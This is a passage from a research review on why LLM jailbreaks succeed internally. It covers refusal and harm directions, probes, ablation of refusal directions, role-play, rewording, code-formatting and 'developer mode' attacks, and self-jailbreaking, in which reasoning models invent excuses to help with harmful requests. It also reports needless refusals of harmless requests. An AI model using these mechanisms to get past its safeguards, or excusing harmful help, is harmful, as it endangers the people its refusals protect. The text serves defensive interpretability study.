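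Ball and colleagues also compared the jailbreak vectors with two others, one made from requests in Italian, which didn't work as a jailbreak, and one that represents happiness. Both were much less similar to the jailbreak vectors than the jailbreak vectors were to each other, so the vectors for different attacks aren't similar just because any two vectors in these networks are.

### Different attacks leave different traces

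Zhao and colleagues found jailbreaks that left the harm signal high, and Ball and colleagues found that it usually fell. Both could be right if the result depends on the attack. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, tested this by measuring harm and refusal separately, at Zhao and colleagues' two positions, for three kinds of attack. They also built new versions of both directions from the model's answers, to see whether the signals changed once it was writing. In a late layer of Llama-3.1-8B, successful attacks gave these results:

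| Attack | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Harm signal during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play with a persona | High | Low | High |
| Iterative rewording | Below harmless requests | Present | High |
| Request formatted as code | Low | Low | Moderate |

With role-play prompts, the model still seems to recognise the harm but doesn't refuse. Code formatting seems to keep the model from recognising the harm, since at the end of the prompt it represented these requests much like harmless ones.

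Rewording doesn't fit either description. It pushed the harm signal below its level for harmless requests, perhaps because the new wording resembled educational material, but the refusal signal remained and the model still complied. Chua and colleagues' claim that jailbreaks succeed by suppressing one or both directions correctly describes this case but doesn't explain it. If harm triggers refusal through a single link, a low harm signal should have produced a low refusal signal too. Either something other than the harmfulness direction was contributing to the refusal signal, or the refusal direction was measuring something besides an intention to refuse. Either way, some other influence must have led the model to comply.

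The pattern was less clear in Qwen-2.5-7B. Code-formatted requests again looked harmless, but role-play and rewording both left moderate to high signals for harm and refusal. The harm signal survived rewording, which fits Latent Guard's success with persuasion prompts on Qwen2. How a jailbreak affects recognition of harm therefore depends on the model as well as the attack, and the Llama results shouldn't be treated as a general classification.

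They also do not explain all of Ball and colleagues' findings. Every jailbreak examined in Vicuna 13B, including role-play, lowered the harm signal. The older models may have represented harm less robustly, or the measurement may have picked up some refusal as well as harm, as Ball and colleagues feared.

For role-play and rewording attacks, the harm signal was strong during the answer in both models. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognises harmful content as it writes it, but too late to change course. This agrees with Kwon's prefill experiments, in which adding a harmfulness direction restored far more refusals near the start of an answer than a little later. However, Chua and colleagues infer that recognition came too late because the model kept answering. They did not test this by changing when the signal appeared. They also measured each kind of attack at the token where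 its signal peaked, which favours finding a strong signal. By that stage, the context also contains harmful text the model has written, which is easier to recognise than a disguised request.

Their training method, which gives *HARC* its name, provides a more practical test. It adjusts a model so that harmful requests and harmful answers activate the harmfulness and refusal directions together. If a jailbreak leaves some recognition of harm, this training should help, and if it leaves none there is little to connect to refusal. The table compares attack success rates before training, after ordinary training on the same examples, and after training with the link:

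| Model and attack | Before | Ordinary refusal training | Training with the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewording | 47.0% | 4.7% | 6.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code formatting | 35.0% | 45.5% | 29.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, rewording | 74.8% | 15.7% | 14.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, code formatting | 41.7% | 50.5% | 34.0% |

Code formatting was still by far the hardest attack to defend against, as we would expect if it hides the harm. Ordinary training did about as well against rewording, so that improvement can't be attributed to the link. The link more clearly helped the model avoid needless refusals. On a set of harmless requests that sound unsafe, the Llama model refused 3.5% after training with the link, compared with 23.9% after ordinary training. The larger Llama-3.1-70B improved from 68.8% to 24.2% against code formatting, which suggests that a more capable model can still recognise some of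 the harm when it is disguised as code.

### Do the harm signal and the refusing parts move together?

*JailbreakScope* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares probe results from the models' activations with the behaviour of particular attention heads, using seven jailbreak strategies on five Llama and Vicuna models. In Llama 2 7B, probes distinguished harmful from harmless prompts with nearly 99% accuracy from about the tenth layer onwards. Three types of probe gave similar results, so the finding doesn't depend on one particular type.

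The probes classified most jailbreaks as safe in the early layers. In the later layers, they still classified some as safe but gradually came to classify others as harmful. Some successful attacks stayed close to the harmful cluster, which is further evidence that a jailbreak doesn't have to hide the harm to work.

However, these probes may have been measuring refusal more than harm. The researchers trained them at the last token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that the model represents refusal more strongly than harm. When He and colleagues converted two of the three probes' directions into words, the safe side gave words such as "Sure" and the harmful side "cannot" and "Sorry", which are ways of responding to a request rather than assessments of its danger.

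He and colleagues also identified one head that contributes most to refusing words and one that contributes most to agreeing words. The values below are for Llama 2 7B, scaled so that the refusal head scores 1 on plain harmful prompts and the agreement head scores 1 on harmless prompts:

| Prompt | Refusal head | Agreement head |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| Harmless request | −0.08 | 1.00 |
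| Optimised string | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Nested fiction | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Automatically evolved templates | 0.28 | 0.07 |

He and colleagues conclude that every strategy suppresses refusal and strengthens agreement, but in their results the optimised strings left the refusal head at full strength. The strings strengthened the agreement head until the two were about equal, which looks like outweighing a refusal rather than preventing one. Arditi and colleagues had found that an optimised string sharply weakened the refusal signal in a small Qwen model, so even one kind of attack may work differently in different networks. The refusal head is also only part of what produces a refusal, and other parts may have been weaker.

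Across the five models, prompts that the probes scored as safer also caused larger shifts in these heads, with correlations between 0.64 and 0.79. Some of that agreement results from the method, because He and colleagues chose the heads by their contribution to particular words, and had chosen those words from the probes' directions. We also can't tell from the correlation whether the heads changed the representation, the representation changed the heads, or an earlier part of the network changed both.

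In some successful jailbreaks, the model first refused and then helped. For the same shift in the heads, the probes scored these prompts as less safe than prompts the model answered directly. In one example, the refusal head was active over the opening words, then faded, and the model began to give useful help.

### What a harm probe detects

All of this evidence depends on treating a pattern in the activations as recognition of harm, and He and colleagues acknowledge that accurate probes don't show that a model uses what they detect. Zhao and colleagues' steering test provides stronger evidence, because changing the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer about harm. However, the test doesn't show how much that direction contributes during a jailbreak.

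A probe can also detect a prompt's topic or tone rather than its harmfulness. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a probe on an early layer separated two collections of harmless text with an AUROC of 0.866, but separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of only 0.643, so it was largely detecting topic. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that harm probes flagged between 29% and 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. If a probe responds to alarming words, the model will appear to recognise the harm when a jailbreak keeps those words and to miss it when a jailbreak replaces them.

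The probe on the middle layer in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* detected harm in plain requests with an AUROC of 0.933, and blocked 89 of 100. But it blocked none of 300 prompts that an adaptive attack had modified, and even the highest-scoring one was well below the threshold. The model may no longer have recognised those requests as harmful, or it may have represented the harm in a form that a probe trained on plain requests couldn't detect.

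*False Sense of Security* (2025) gives a reason to take the second possibility seriously. Its probes confused malicious requests with cleaned-up versions that had a different meaning, apparently because the probes had learned surface patterns. When asked to classify requests, the same models correctly identified between 96.5% and 99.8% of the malicious ones in two standard collections, so they could judge harm much better than the probes suggested. But judging a request is a different task from answering it, and a model may not make that judgement unless asked.

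More powerful probes recover more information, but their results are harder to interpret. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) trained probes with 12.6 million weights on the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B. They reached an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, of 99% on a collection that includes jailbreaks and 83% to 84% on two others. A probe of that size can infer that a request is harmful from details that the model represents but never combines into a judgement. A simple direction is less able to do this, so the results from Zhao and colleagues and from Chua and colleagues are better evidence about the model itself.

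The result depends on the layer measured as well as the token. In Llama-3.1-8B, Chua and colleagues found that the harmfulness and refusal directions largely overlapped around layer 12 and were almost perpendicular by layer 27. Looking only at layer 12 would suggest that harm and refusal are one signal. They therefore checked the attacks' patterns across many layers and found them consistent wherever the directions were separate. Across five model families, however, the separation within the prompt was clearest in Llama and Gemma, and weaker in Mistral and Qwen.

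A probe that combines layers can detect harm that a probe on one layer misses. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) tested linear probes on jailbreaks that sought help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The probes resisted these attacks about as well as entire models fine-tuned to detect such content, but they did worse when they used fewer layers. Because they used the answer as well as the prompt, their success doesn't show that the model had recognised the harm before it began to write.

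## Is there one refusal mechanism or many?

The rule view is simplest if every jailbreak defeats the same component. Developers could then find that component, protect it and expect the protection to hold against new attacks. If refusal depends on many components, or each kind of attack defeats a different one, "the refusal rule" loosely describes a tendency spread through the network. That is closer to the probability view. The two views could also be combined if many detectors feed one stage that produces the refusal.

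Arditi and colleagues showed that removing one direction can end most refusals, but they did not establish whether removing other directions would also work, or whether all jailbreaks act on the same direction.

### Cones of refusal directions

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) looked for other refusal directions in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. They counted a direction only if adding more of it made refusal steadily more likely, and removing it made the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones.

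Many directions met these conditions, and they formed cones. A cone contains every combination of a few perpendicular directions $b_1,\dots,b_N$ in which no weight is negative and at least one is positive:

$$\lambda_1 b_1+\dots+\lambda_N b_N,\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0$$

In two dimensions, a cone of this kind is the quarter of the plane between two arrows at right angles. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. However, the weakest directions in a cone controlled refusal less well as the number of dimensions grew.

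Perpendicular directions can still affect each other. If $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular and have length 1, removing $v$ from an activation $x$ leaves the component along $u$ unchanged:

$$u\cdot\big(x-(v\cdot x)\,v\big)=u\cdot x-(v\cdot x)(u\cdot v)=u\cdot x$$

The next layer, however, computes its output from the altered activation and may therefore write less along $u$. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this, so they introduced a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions $u$ and $v$ are representationally independent if removing either one does not change how closely the activations line up with the other at any layer.

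Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions that barely affected one another, and removing any one of them ended refusal far more often than removing a random direction. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together raised the attack success rate further, and removing four or more raised it above the rate from removing the usual difference-in-means direction. They conclude that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal.

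A network with a single mechanism could give much the same results, however. In an invented example, refusal depends on one sum of two perpendicular components:

$$\text{log-odds of refusal}=s_1+s_2-15$$

Harmful requests have the values (10, 10) and harmless ones (0, 10), so the log-odds are +5 and −5. The difference-in-means direction contains only the first component, because the second is the same for both kinds of request. Removing either component from a harmful request lowers the log-odds to −5, and removing both lowers them to −15. Removing any direction between the two gives log-odds between −5 and −15. This network has a two-dimensional cone and two independent directions whose effects add up, but a single sum determines whether it refuses.

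The evidence for separate mechanisms would be stronger if studies showed that refusing different requests depends on different directions, or that different attacks suppress different directions. Wollschläger and colleagues optimised strings of text that greatly reduced the model's activation along one of their independent directions, and these strings jailbroke the model 36% of the time. But they also optimised the strings to make an agreeable answer likely, so the reduced activation may not have caused the compliance.

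### Different reasons to refuse

Models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to harm, for example because a question is too vague or assumes the model has a body. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, in three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, and some were nearly perpendicular. The directions formed two clusters, one for safety and content policy and one for requests the model could not fulfil or understand.

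Despite these differences, adding any of the 11 directions had a similar effect on how often the model refused. At the strengths reported for Gemma, every direction made it refuse at least 92% of the prompts that warranted refusal and at least 93% of the harmless ones. The directions differed more in the wording they produced. Some led the model to say that it isn't human, while others led it to give moral objections or short expressions of confusion.

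We would expect similar curves if refusal depends on one weighted sum of the activations. Let $w$ be the vector of weights and $a$ the log-odds of refusal before steering. Adding α units of direction $r$ gives

$$\text{log-odds of refusal}=a+\alpha\,(w\cdot r)$$

Every direction that overlaps positively with $w$ then produces the same S-shaped curve in probability, though some directions need more steering than others. The Gemma figures above can't confirm this, because any sufficiently strong push towards refusal makes the model refuse nearly everything.

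Removing the directions is more informative. The table shows the share of refused harmful prompts that each model stopped refusing. The mixed direction comes from prompts of all 11 kinds:

| Model | Range for the 11 separate directions | Mixed direction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% to 14.1% | 81.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.1% to 39.1% | 69.5% |
| Qwen 7B | 0.9% to 73.5% | 87.1% |

A single direction computed from mixed prompts ended most refusals, so the different kinds of refusal probably share a component. Mixing the prompts may have helped by averaging out features specific to each kind. The low figures for the separate safety directions are hard to reconcile with Arditi and colleagues' results, but each of these directions came from only 32 prompts of each type, compared with 128 in the earlier study.

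The researchers found further signs of a shared component when they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of thousands. Ideally, each feature represents one recognisable thing, such as a request for something illegal. A small set of features was active across many kinds of refusal, while many others, such as those associated with legal disclaimers, were active in only one or a few kinds.

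### Do different jailbreaks leave the same traces?

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) tested whether different attacks succeed for the same internal reasons. They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 attack methods, then trained probes to predict success from the activations at the last token of the prompt.

They used both linear and non-linear probes. A linear probe relies on a single weighted sum, which prevents it from learning some simple patterns. Suppose an attack succeeds if it uses a persona or a code format, but fails if it uses both or neither. A linear probe gives the persona a weight $w_1$, the code format a weight $w_2$, and adds a constant $c$. To be right about the other three cases, it needs

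$$w_1+c>0,\qquad w_2+c>0,\qquad c<0$$

Adding the first two inequalities gives $w_1+w_2+c>-c>0$, so the probe wrongly predicts success when both features are present. A non-linear probe can learn the exception because it computes intermediate quantities before making its prediction.

When the training data included every kind of attack, the probes predicted whether an attack would succeed with more than 80% accuracy on three models and at least 70% on two others. Guessing would give 50%. Kirch and colleagues then left each of the ten most successful attacks out of the training data in turn and tested the probes on it. Average accuracy was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. Non-linear probes also transferred poorly. Probes transferred better on Ministral 8B, which had no explicit safety fine-tuning.

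Kirch and colleagues infer that different attacks exploit different features. The probes would also transfer poorly if they had partly learned to recognise the attacks themselves. On Llama 3.1 8B, the median attack succeeded 4% of the time and the best one 40%, so recognising the best attack helps a probe predict success. This doesn't help with an attack the probe has never seen, even if all the attacks defeat the same component.

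The researchers also tested whether the features their probes had found affect behaviour. While the models answered harmful requests that contained no jailbreak, the researchers shifted the models' activations towards patterns that a probe associated with successful or failed jailbreaks. Shifts guided by the non-linear probes changed harmful compliance more than those guided by linear ones, with little effect on a broad test of knowledge. The probes had therefore found something that can influence compliance, but because the requests contained no jailbreaks, the experiment can't show that each attack relies on its own features.

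Ball and colleagues found that a vector from one kind of attack could block others, which seems to conflict with the poor transfer of probes from one kind of attack to another. Both results make sense if attacks change different features at first but later weaken the same refusal stage. The vector can then block other attacks by restoring that stage, even though the probes may have learned the differences between attacks.

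### Backup features

If a network has spare refusal components, removing one at a time can be misleading. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to find groups of features whose removal ended refusal in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Across 861 harmful prompts, they identified 110 such features in Llama and 2,538 in Gemma. Removing the same number of random active features almost never ended refusal.

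77 of Llama's features and 1,656 of Gemma's were inactive on prompts where they appeared to matter. When Prakash and colleagues left these features alone and removed only the others, refusal ended on 372 prompts in Llama, down from about 600, and on 103 in Gemma, down from about 280. They conclude that some features are backups that switch on only when other features are removed.

Removing a single component sometimes has no effect on refusal, possibly because other components take over its role. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* reports that a small Qwen model still refused every harmful request after an entire attention layer was removed. This result is consistent with a refusal tendency spread throughout the network, but also with a more compact mechanism that has backup components.

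However, the Llama features may not be backups for refusal. Of those that switched on, 74% did so on special system tokens, and about 97% of these on the token that marks the beginning of the text. Later text can't affect that token's activations, so a feature that switches on there must do so because other features were removed, not because the request is harmful. The evidence for backup features is better in Gemma. When the researchers activated its dormant features, Gemma called meditation harmful and, at higher activation values, refused to discuss it.

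The number of features also depends on the autoencoder's dictionary. Prakash and colleagues cite a finding that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starts share only about 30% of their features. So having thousands of features in Gemma doesn't mean there are thousands of refusal mechanisms.

### Repairing one jailbreak at a time

A direction averaged over many prompts can hide differences between individual attacks. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, instead looked for the smallest set of changes that would make a particular successful jailbreak fail. Their method, LOCA, works as follows:

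1. Run the plain request, which the model refuses, and the jailbreak, which succeeds, and save both sets of activations.
2. Match the tokens of the two prompts, repeating or skipping tokens where their lengths differ.
3. Estimate which sparse-autoencoder feature, at which token, would bring the prediction for the first word of the answer closest to the original refusal.
4. Copy that feature's value from the plain run into the jailbroken run, then repeat the search with the change in place.

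Repeating the search matters because one change can alter the effect of the next. LOCA restored refusal in Llama 3.1 8B after about six changes on average, while two earlier methods generally failed even after twenty. It needed about nine changes in the later layers of Gemma 3 27B.

This is a fairer test than amplifying refusal because the copied values come from the plain request. In one example, the jailbreak told Llama to act as if it were in a special developer mode. Two changes in a middle layer restored refusal. One raised a feature associated with harmful requests, and the other lowered a feature associated with harmless requests for code. This suggests that the jailbreak had weakened the first feature, which favours refusal, and strengthened the second, which favours compliance.

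The location of LOCA's changes gives some support to the idea that different jailbreaks share a stage of processing. In Llama's early layers, LOCA mostly changed tokens in the user's instruction. In the middle layers, it increasingly changed punctuation and the template tokens between the instruction and the answer, where Zhao and colleagues had found the refusal signal. Information about different jailbreaks may therefore start in different words and converge at the same few positions.

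The six changes don't necessarily correspond to six separate causes, though. LOCA searches for the smallest set of changes that restores refusal, which may differ from what the jailbreak altered most, and other small sets might work equally well. Kumar and Ahuja also mostly counted refusal as restored when the first token matched that of the original refusal, but they found that this test sometimes failed.

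### The effects of training

Even if each model has one refusal mechanism, different models may have different ones. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to train Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B to refuse: imitation of examples, imitation of the same examples with written reasoning added, and preference training on pairs of accepted and rejected responses.

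In all three models, each training method produced a different refusal direction, with the directions from imitation and preference training closest to each other. The components that affected refusal also differed by method. In Llama, the largest effect after imitation training came from an attention head that worked against refusal. After training with reasoning, the largest effect came from one of the MLP blocks, which process each token position separately. After preference training, the effect was spread over several of these blocks. In Gemma, the effect was spread fairly evenly over many components after both imitation and preference training.

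Preference training also gave Llama the lowest attack success rate on StrongREJECT, 1.2% compared with 34.3% after imitation training. But preference training used a different set of examples, so the training objective may not explain the whole difference. The researchers located the components using pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, so their results don't show what happens to those components during a jailbreak.

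Random variation in pretraining also affects which attacks work. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) measured how often each of 150 small models failed to refuse each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts. When two models shared a pretraining run but received the safety-training examples in a different order, their failure rates had a correlation of 0.984. When the models came from separate pretraining runs on the same data, the correlation fell to 0.811. The best of 91 attack templates for one model was also the best for the other in 67% of pairs that shared a pretraining run and 27% of pairs that didn't.

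These results suggest that much of what makes a particular jailbreak work is already present before safety training begins, but they come from outputs, so they don't identify any refusal component. The same safety training could add a similar refusal stage to each network but connect it to representations that differ between pretraining runs.

### How a refusal builds up across the prompt

Most of the directions above come from activations near the end of the prompt. In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) also traced refusal through earlier tokens. They paired harmful requests with harmless ones that differed in a key word, such as "bomb" and "cake". They then copied activations from the harmful run into the harmless run, at one token and a few neighbouring layers at a time, and checked whether the model refused.

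Across 40 pairs, the copied activations caused refusal most often when they came from the middle layers at the tokens just after the harmful word. The effect weakened over the following tokens. In the example the researchers examined most closely, it partly recovered at the last token but stayed below its earlier peak. It also moved to deeper layers at later tokens. Hu and colleagues call this pattern a refusal trajectory.

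An optimised string placed after the request cannot erase the refusal signal at the tokens before it, but it can still stop that signal from affecting the answer. A probe at the last token could then detect little sign of refusal even though the signal was strong earlier in the prompt.

The researchers trained a detector on activations from many layers and tokens, using ordinary harmful and harmless prompts with known jailbreaks removed. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of difficult harmless prompts, it caught 85.4% to 96.5% of attacks with optimised strings, depending on the model, and at least 98.8% of automatically evolved jailbreaks written in natural language. In the natural-language jailbreaks, the placement of the text doesn't guarantee that an earlier signal survives.

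However, the detector could be responding to harmful content rather than a refusal in progress. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that copying activations shows which ones are sufficient for refusal, but not which components are necessary. They also expect the detector to miss encoded requests that the model doesn't understand. Such a request would not start the refusal trajectory, while an optimised string would interrupt it later, so the two attacks could defeat the same mechanism at different points.

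### A shared pathway or separate mechanisms?

The evidence fits a partly shared refusal stage with many inputs better than a complete, separate mechanism for each attack. One mixed direction ended most refusals of several kinds, and vectors from one attack could block other attacks. Chua and colleagues' three patterns of harm and refusal signals are consistent with this, because attacks can weaken different inputs or outweigh the refusal that the shared stage produces.

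Refusals inevitably share some of their mechanism near the output, because most begin with one of a few words. In an extreme example from *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), many features made up a small model's refusal direction, but only one of them produced the opening word and carried the direction's causal effect. A shared refusal mechanism has to act earlier in the network to be more than a shared opening word.

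*Recoverable but Unused* (2026) provides some of the best evidence against a single pathway. In Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 9B, removing one language's refusal direction ended between 33% and 92% of refusals in another, while removing random directions ended none. But when text replaced letters with similar-looking characters, removing the ordinary English direction from models with 1 to 4 billion weights eliminated the refusal opening in at most 2% of cases. These refusals may have used another pathway, or the direction may have worked less well on unfamiliar text.

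A decisive experiment would choose one component from plain requests, before looking at any jailbreaks, and then test it on many kinds of attack in the same model. For each successful jailbreak, the researchers would restore that component to its value for the same request without the attack, leaving the jailbreak in the prompt. They would sample full answers and compare the result with restoring other components by the same amount. The possible outcomes would have different explanations:

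| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Refusal returns for every kind of attack | The attacks weaken one shared stage |
| Refusal returns for some kinds, while a different component restores it for the others | The attacks defeat separate mechanisms |
| The component was already at its normal value, but the model complied | The attack outweighed the refusal signal or blocked it later |
| Refusal returns only after many small repairs | Refusal is spread through the network |

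The researchers would also need to remove the component while the model processes jailbreak prompts that it normally refuses. If the component is a shared stage that refusals need, the model should stop refusing these prompts too. If it still refuses, the researchers would have to check whether the removal had activated a backup before concluding that the model had been using a separate mechanism all along.

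## What changes when models reason and when rules are written down?

Most of the models described so far begin their answer straight after the prompt. Reasoning models first write a chain of thought, which can run to thousands of words. If such a model writes that a policy prohibits a certain kind of request, identifies the user's request as that kind and then refuses, it seems to be following a rule in the ordinary sense.

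On the probability view, a model treats a sentence about a policy like any other text in the context. The sentence makes refusal more likely, much as a refusing phrase at the start of an answer does, but other sentences can outweigh it. The two views differ on whether the written rule determines the answer or is one of several influences on it.

A reasoning model's chance of refusing a request $x$ is an average over all the chains of thought $c$ that it might write:

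$$P(\text{refuse}\mid x)=\sum_c P(c\mid x)\,P(\text{refuse}\mid x,c)$$

Suppose that 90% of the chains of reasoning a model writes for some request lead to refusal 99.9% of the time, and the other 10% lead to refusal 0.1% of the time. Once the chain is complete, the answer is almost certain, as it would be if the model were following a rule. But the model samples the chain at random, so it gives harmful help about one time in ten.

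### Training a model on a written policy

OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment in December 2024. As Yamaguchi and colleagues describe it, the model first learns from examples to recall a written safety specification and reason about how it applies. The model is then trained with reinforcement learning, using rewards from a judge model that takes safety into account.

This training still works by changing probabilities, making chains of thought that apply the policy correctly more likely. The model can still recall the policy incorrectly, misapply it or fail to mention it. The method may generalise better because a model that reasons about a policy might work out that it covers a harmful request in an unfamiliar form, which a model trained only on examples of refusal may not recognise.

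Evidence on how well the method resists attacks is mixed and mostly indirect. Yamaguchi and colleagues cite research in which longer reasoning made models more robust, and also attacks that work specifically on reasoning models. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) cites attacks that succeed even against models trained to reason about safety.

OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, one model trained this way, has public weights, so researchers can examine it directly. It refused most of the requests in Yamaguchi and colleagues' tests, but removing a refusal direction from its activations made it comply with more harmful requests. Some of the lost refusals may be due to the damage to general abilities mentioned earlier, which typically lowered the four models' scores on ordinary reasoning tests by 5% to 30%. Even so, the model's refusals still depended at least partly on the activations that control refusal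 in other models, although it had learned a written policy.

### How far the chain of thought determines the answer

Yamaguchi and colleagues also measured how much a model's answer depends on which reasoning chain it happens to write. They gave four reasoning models 1,946 harmful or borderline requests, sampled five chains per request, and then sampled five answers from each chain. A judge scored every answer from 0 for refusal to 1 for full help.

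The researchers compared the spread of scores across all the answers to a request with the spread among answers that shared a reasoning chain. For example, if one chain always leads to refusal and another always leads to full help, the standard deviation is 0.5 overall but zero within each chain. Fixing the chain reduced the spread substantially in all four models. In GPT-OSS-20B, the average standard deviation within a chain was only 0.003, partly because the model refused nearly everything.

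A given prompt produces the same starting activations on every run, so if answers differ consistently between reasoning chains, the difference must come from the words the model sampled. The chain therefore affects the answer. But a complete chain often ends by stating whether the model should refuse, and fixing that sentence would make the answer predictable even if the earlier reasoning had contributed nothing.

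To find out when the outcome was settled, the researchers kept only the first few sentences of a chain of reasoning and had the model generate the rest ten times from each starting point. They did this for 32 requests per model, chosen because different chains led to opposite outcomes. In a Llama model trained to imitate the reasoning of the larger DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence often determined the outcome. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome became clear more gradually.

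The Llama result doesn't look much like a model applying a rule. Two opening sentences described the same request in slightly different words, but their average scores over 15 runs each were 0.98 and 0.00. The same sentences had broadly similar effects on a Qwen model trained from the same teacher model. Both models may have learned from that teacher to associate certain phrasings with refusal. If so, the first sentence already makes one outcome likely, and the reasoning that follows mostly elaborates it.

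GPT-OSS-20B's slower pattern is closer to what we would expect from a model that works through a policy, but it would also fit a model in which each sentence adds a little to the log-odds. GPT-OSS-20B differs from the other model in size as well as training, so the comparison can't show that deliberative alignment caused the difference.

### Refusal in the activations and in the text

Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, tried to separate the effect of the chain from that of the refusal direction. They used the same DeepSeek-trained Llama model and 100 harmful requests, all of which it normally refused. They steered the model's activations away from refusal and varied what happened to the chain of thought:

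| Steering away from refusal | Chain of thought | Requests the model complied with |
|---|---|---|
| No | Original | 0% |
| Yes | Original | 39% or 43% |
| Yes | None | 70% |
| Yes | Written again under steering | 94% |
| No | The chain written under steering | 48% |

The second row has two figures because the researchers computed the direction at two positions, the end of the instruction (39%) and the end of the reasoning (43%). The other steered rows use the direction from the end of the instruction.

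Steering reversed 39% of refusals when the model's original chain of thought was kept, compared with 70% when there was no chain. Letting the model write a new chain under steering raised compliance to 94%. The researchers then turned the steering off but kept the new chain, and the model still complied with 48% of the requests. The text alone was therefore enough to reverse nearly half of the refusals. For the rest, the network's response to the request still produced a refusal, even with a chain written under steering towards compliance.

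Yang and colleagues conclude that the activations and the chain of thought together encode refusal. The two aren't fully separate, because text can influence the answer only through the activations the network computes from it. The experiment distinguishes an effect that disappears when the steering stops from one that persists through the text in the context.

The figures also allow a rough check on how the two pushes combine. If steering and the new chain were independent ways of defeating refusal, each with its own chance of success, together they should work on

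$$1-(1-0.39)(1-0.48)\approx 68\%$$

of the requests. The actual figure was 94%. Adding the effects in log-odds comes closer, though it requires a starting value that 0 successes out of 100 can't supply. If we assume that compliance started at 3%, the sum predicts 95%, and if it started at 1%, the sum predicts 98%. The result therefore resembles two influences that add up. It is only one combination, averaged over requests whose starting points probably differed.

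The researchers tested only one model, and steering its activations isn't the same as giving it a jailbreak prompt. The classifier that labelled the answers agreed with human labels on 86% of a separate set of 50. Yang and colleagues noticed that normal chains emphasised ethical reasons while steered ones left them out, but they did not test whether deleting those reasons would change the answer. The chain as a whole clearly affects the answer, but the effect may not come from the part that cites a principle.

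### When reasoning leads to compliance

Reasoning can also lead a model to help with a request it would otherwise refuse. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking. The user makes a plain harmful request without a jailbreak prompt, and the model's chain of thought contains an excuse for helping, such as an assumed innocent purpose that the user never mentioned.

Yong and Bach studied open models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights that had been given extra training on harmless maths, science or coding problems. The models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the StrongREJECT requests before that training and to between 60% and 95% afterwards. These figures include fairly mild harm, because the judge used a threshold of 2 on a scale from 1 to 5. Self-jailbreaking preceded between 20% and 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model, so it explains only part of the increase.

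In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the chain also stated that the request was harmful or illegal. When asked directly whether the requests were unsafe, the models answered correctly 95% to 99% of the time. This second result is weaker evidence, because every request in the collection was harmful and a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2026) also finds that reasoning models can recognise harm and that most of their safety failures arise in later reasoning steps.

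To see what the excuses do inside a network, Yong and Bach examined s1.1-7B, a Qwen model trained on 1,000 reasoning problems. They tracked one direction for compliance and another for perceived harm. The extra training had already moved the model far towards compliance at the last token of the prompt, before it wrote any reasoning, and the excuses added to that shift.

They then took 102 hand-labelled self-jailbreaking sentences and had the model rewrite each one until it no longer contained an excuse, leaving the earlier reasoning unchanged. The original sentences raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered the perceived-harm score by 2.9. The rewritten sentences changed these scores by only −0.2 and 0.1 respectively. This shows that the excuse, rather than its position in the chain, changed the activations. The researchers measured only activations in this test, so it doesn't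 show how many answers would have become refusals.

A steering experiment partly fills that gap. Without steering, about 90% of the answers that followed an excuse outlined how to carry out the request. Adding the perceived-harm direction immediately after the excuse brought refusals back, and stronger steering produced more of them. Perceived harm therefore seems to influence the answer by degrees, even after the model has written a justification for helping.

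Yong and Bach also tested a remedy that resembles deliberative alignment. They retrained s1.1-7B with added examples of reasoning grounded in AI companies' usage policies. Fifty examples were enough to raise the model's refusal rate above 95% on two collections of harmful requests, without reducing its scores in maths and science.

The retrained model still wrote excuses in about 37% of its safe responses, but it refused anyway. Yong and Bach found that the training had made the model less compliant in general. If it had taught the model to apply the policy as a rule, we might expect the excuses to disappear or the model to rebut them. A general drop in compliance can lead to refusals even if excuses have as much effect as before. Suppose an excuse adds 3 to the log-odds of compliance both before and after retraining. A model that starts at −1 ends at +2 and complies 88% of the time. If retraining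 lowers the starting point to −6, the model ends at −3 and complies 5% of the time.

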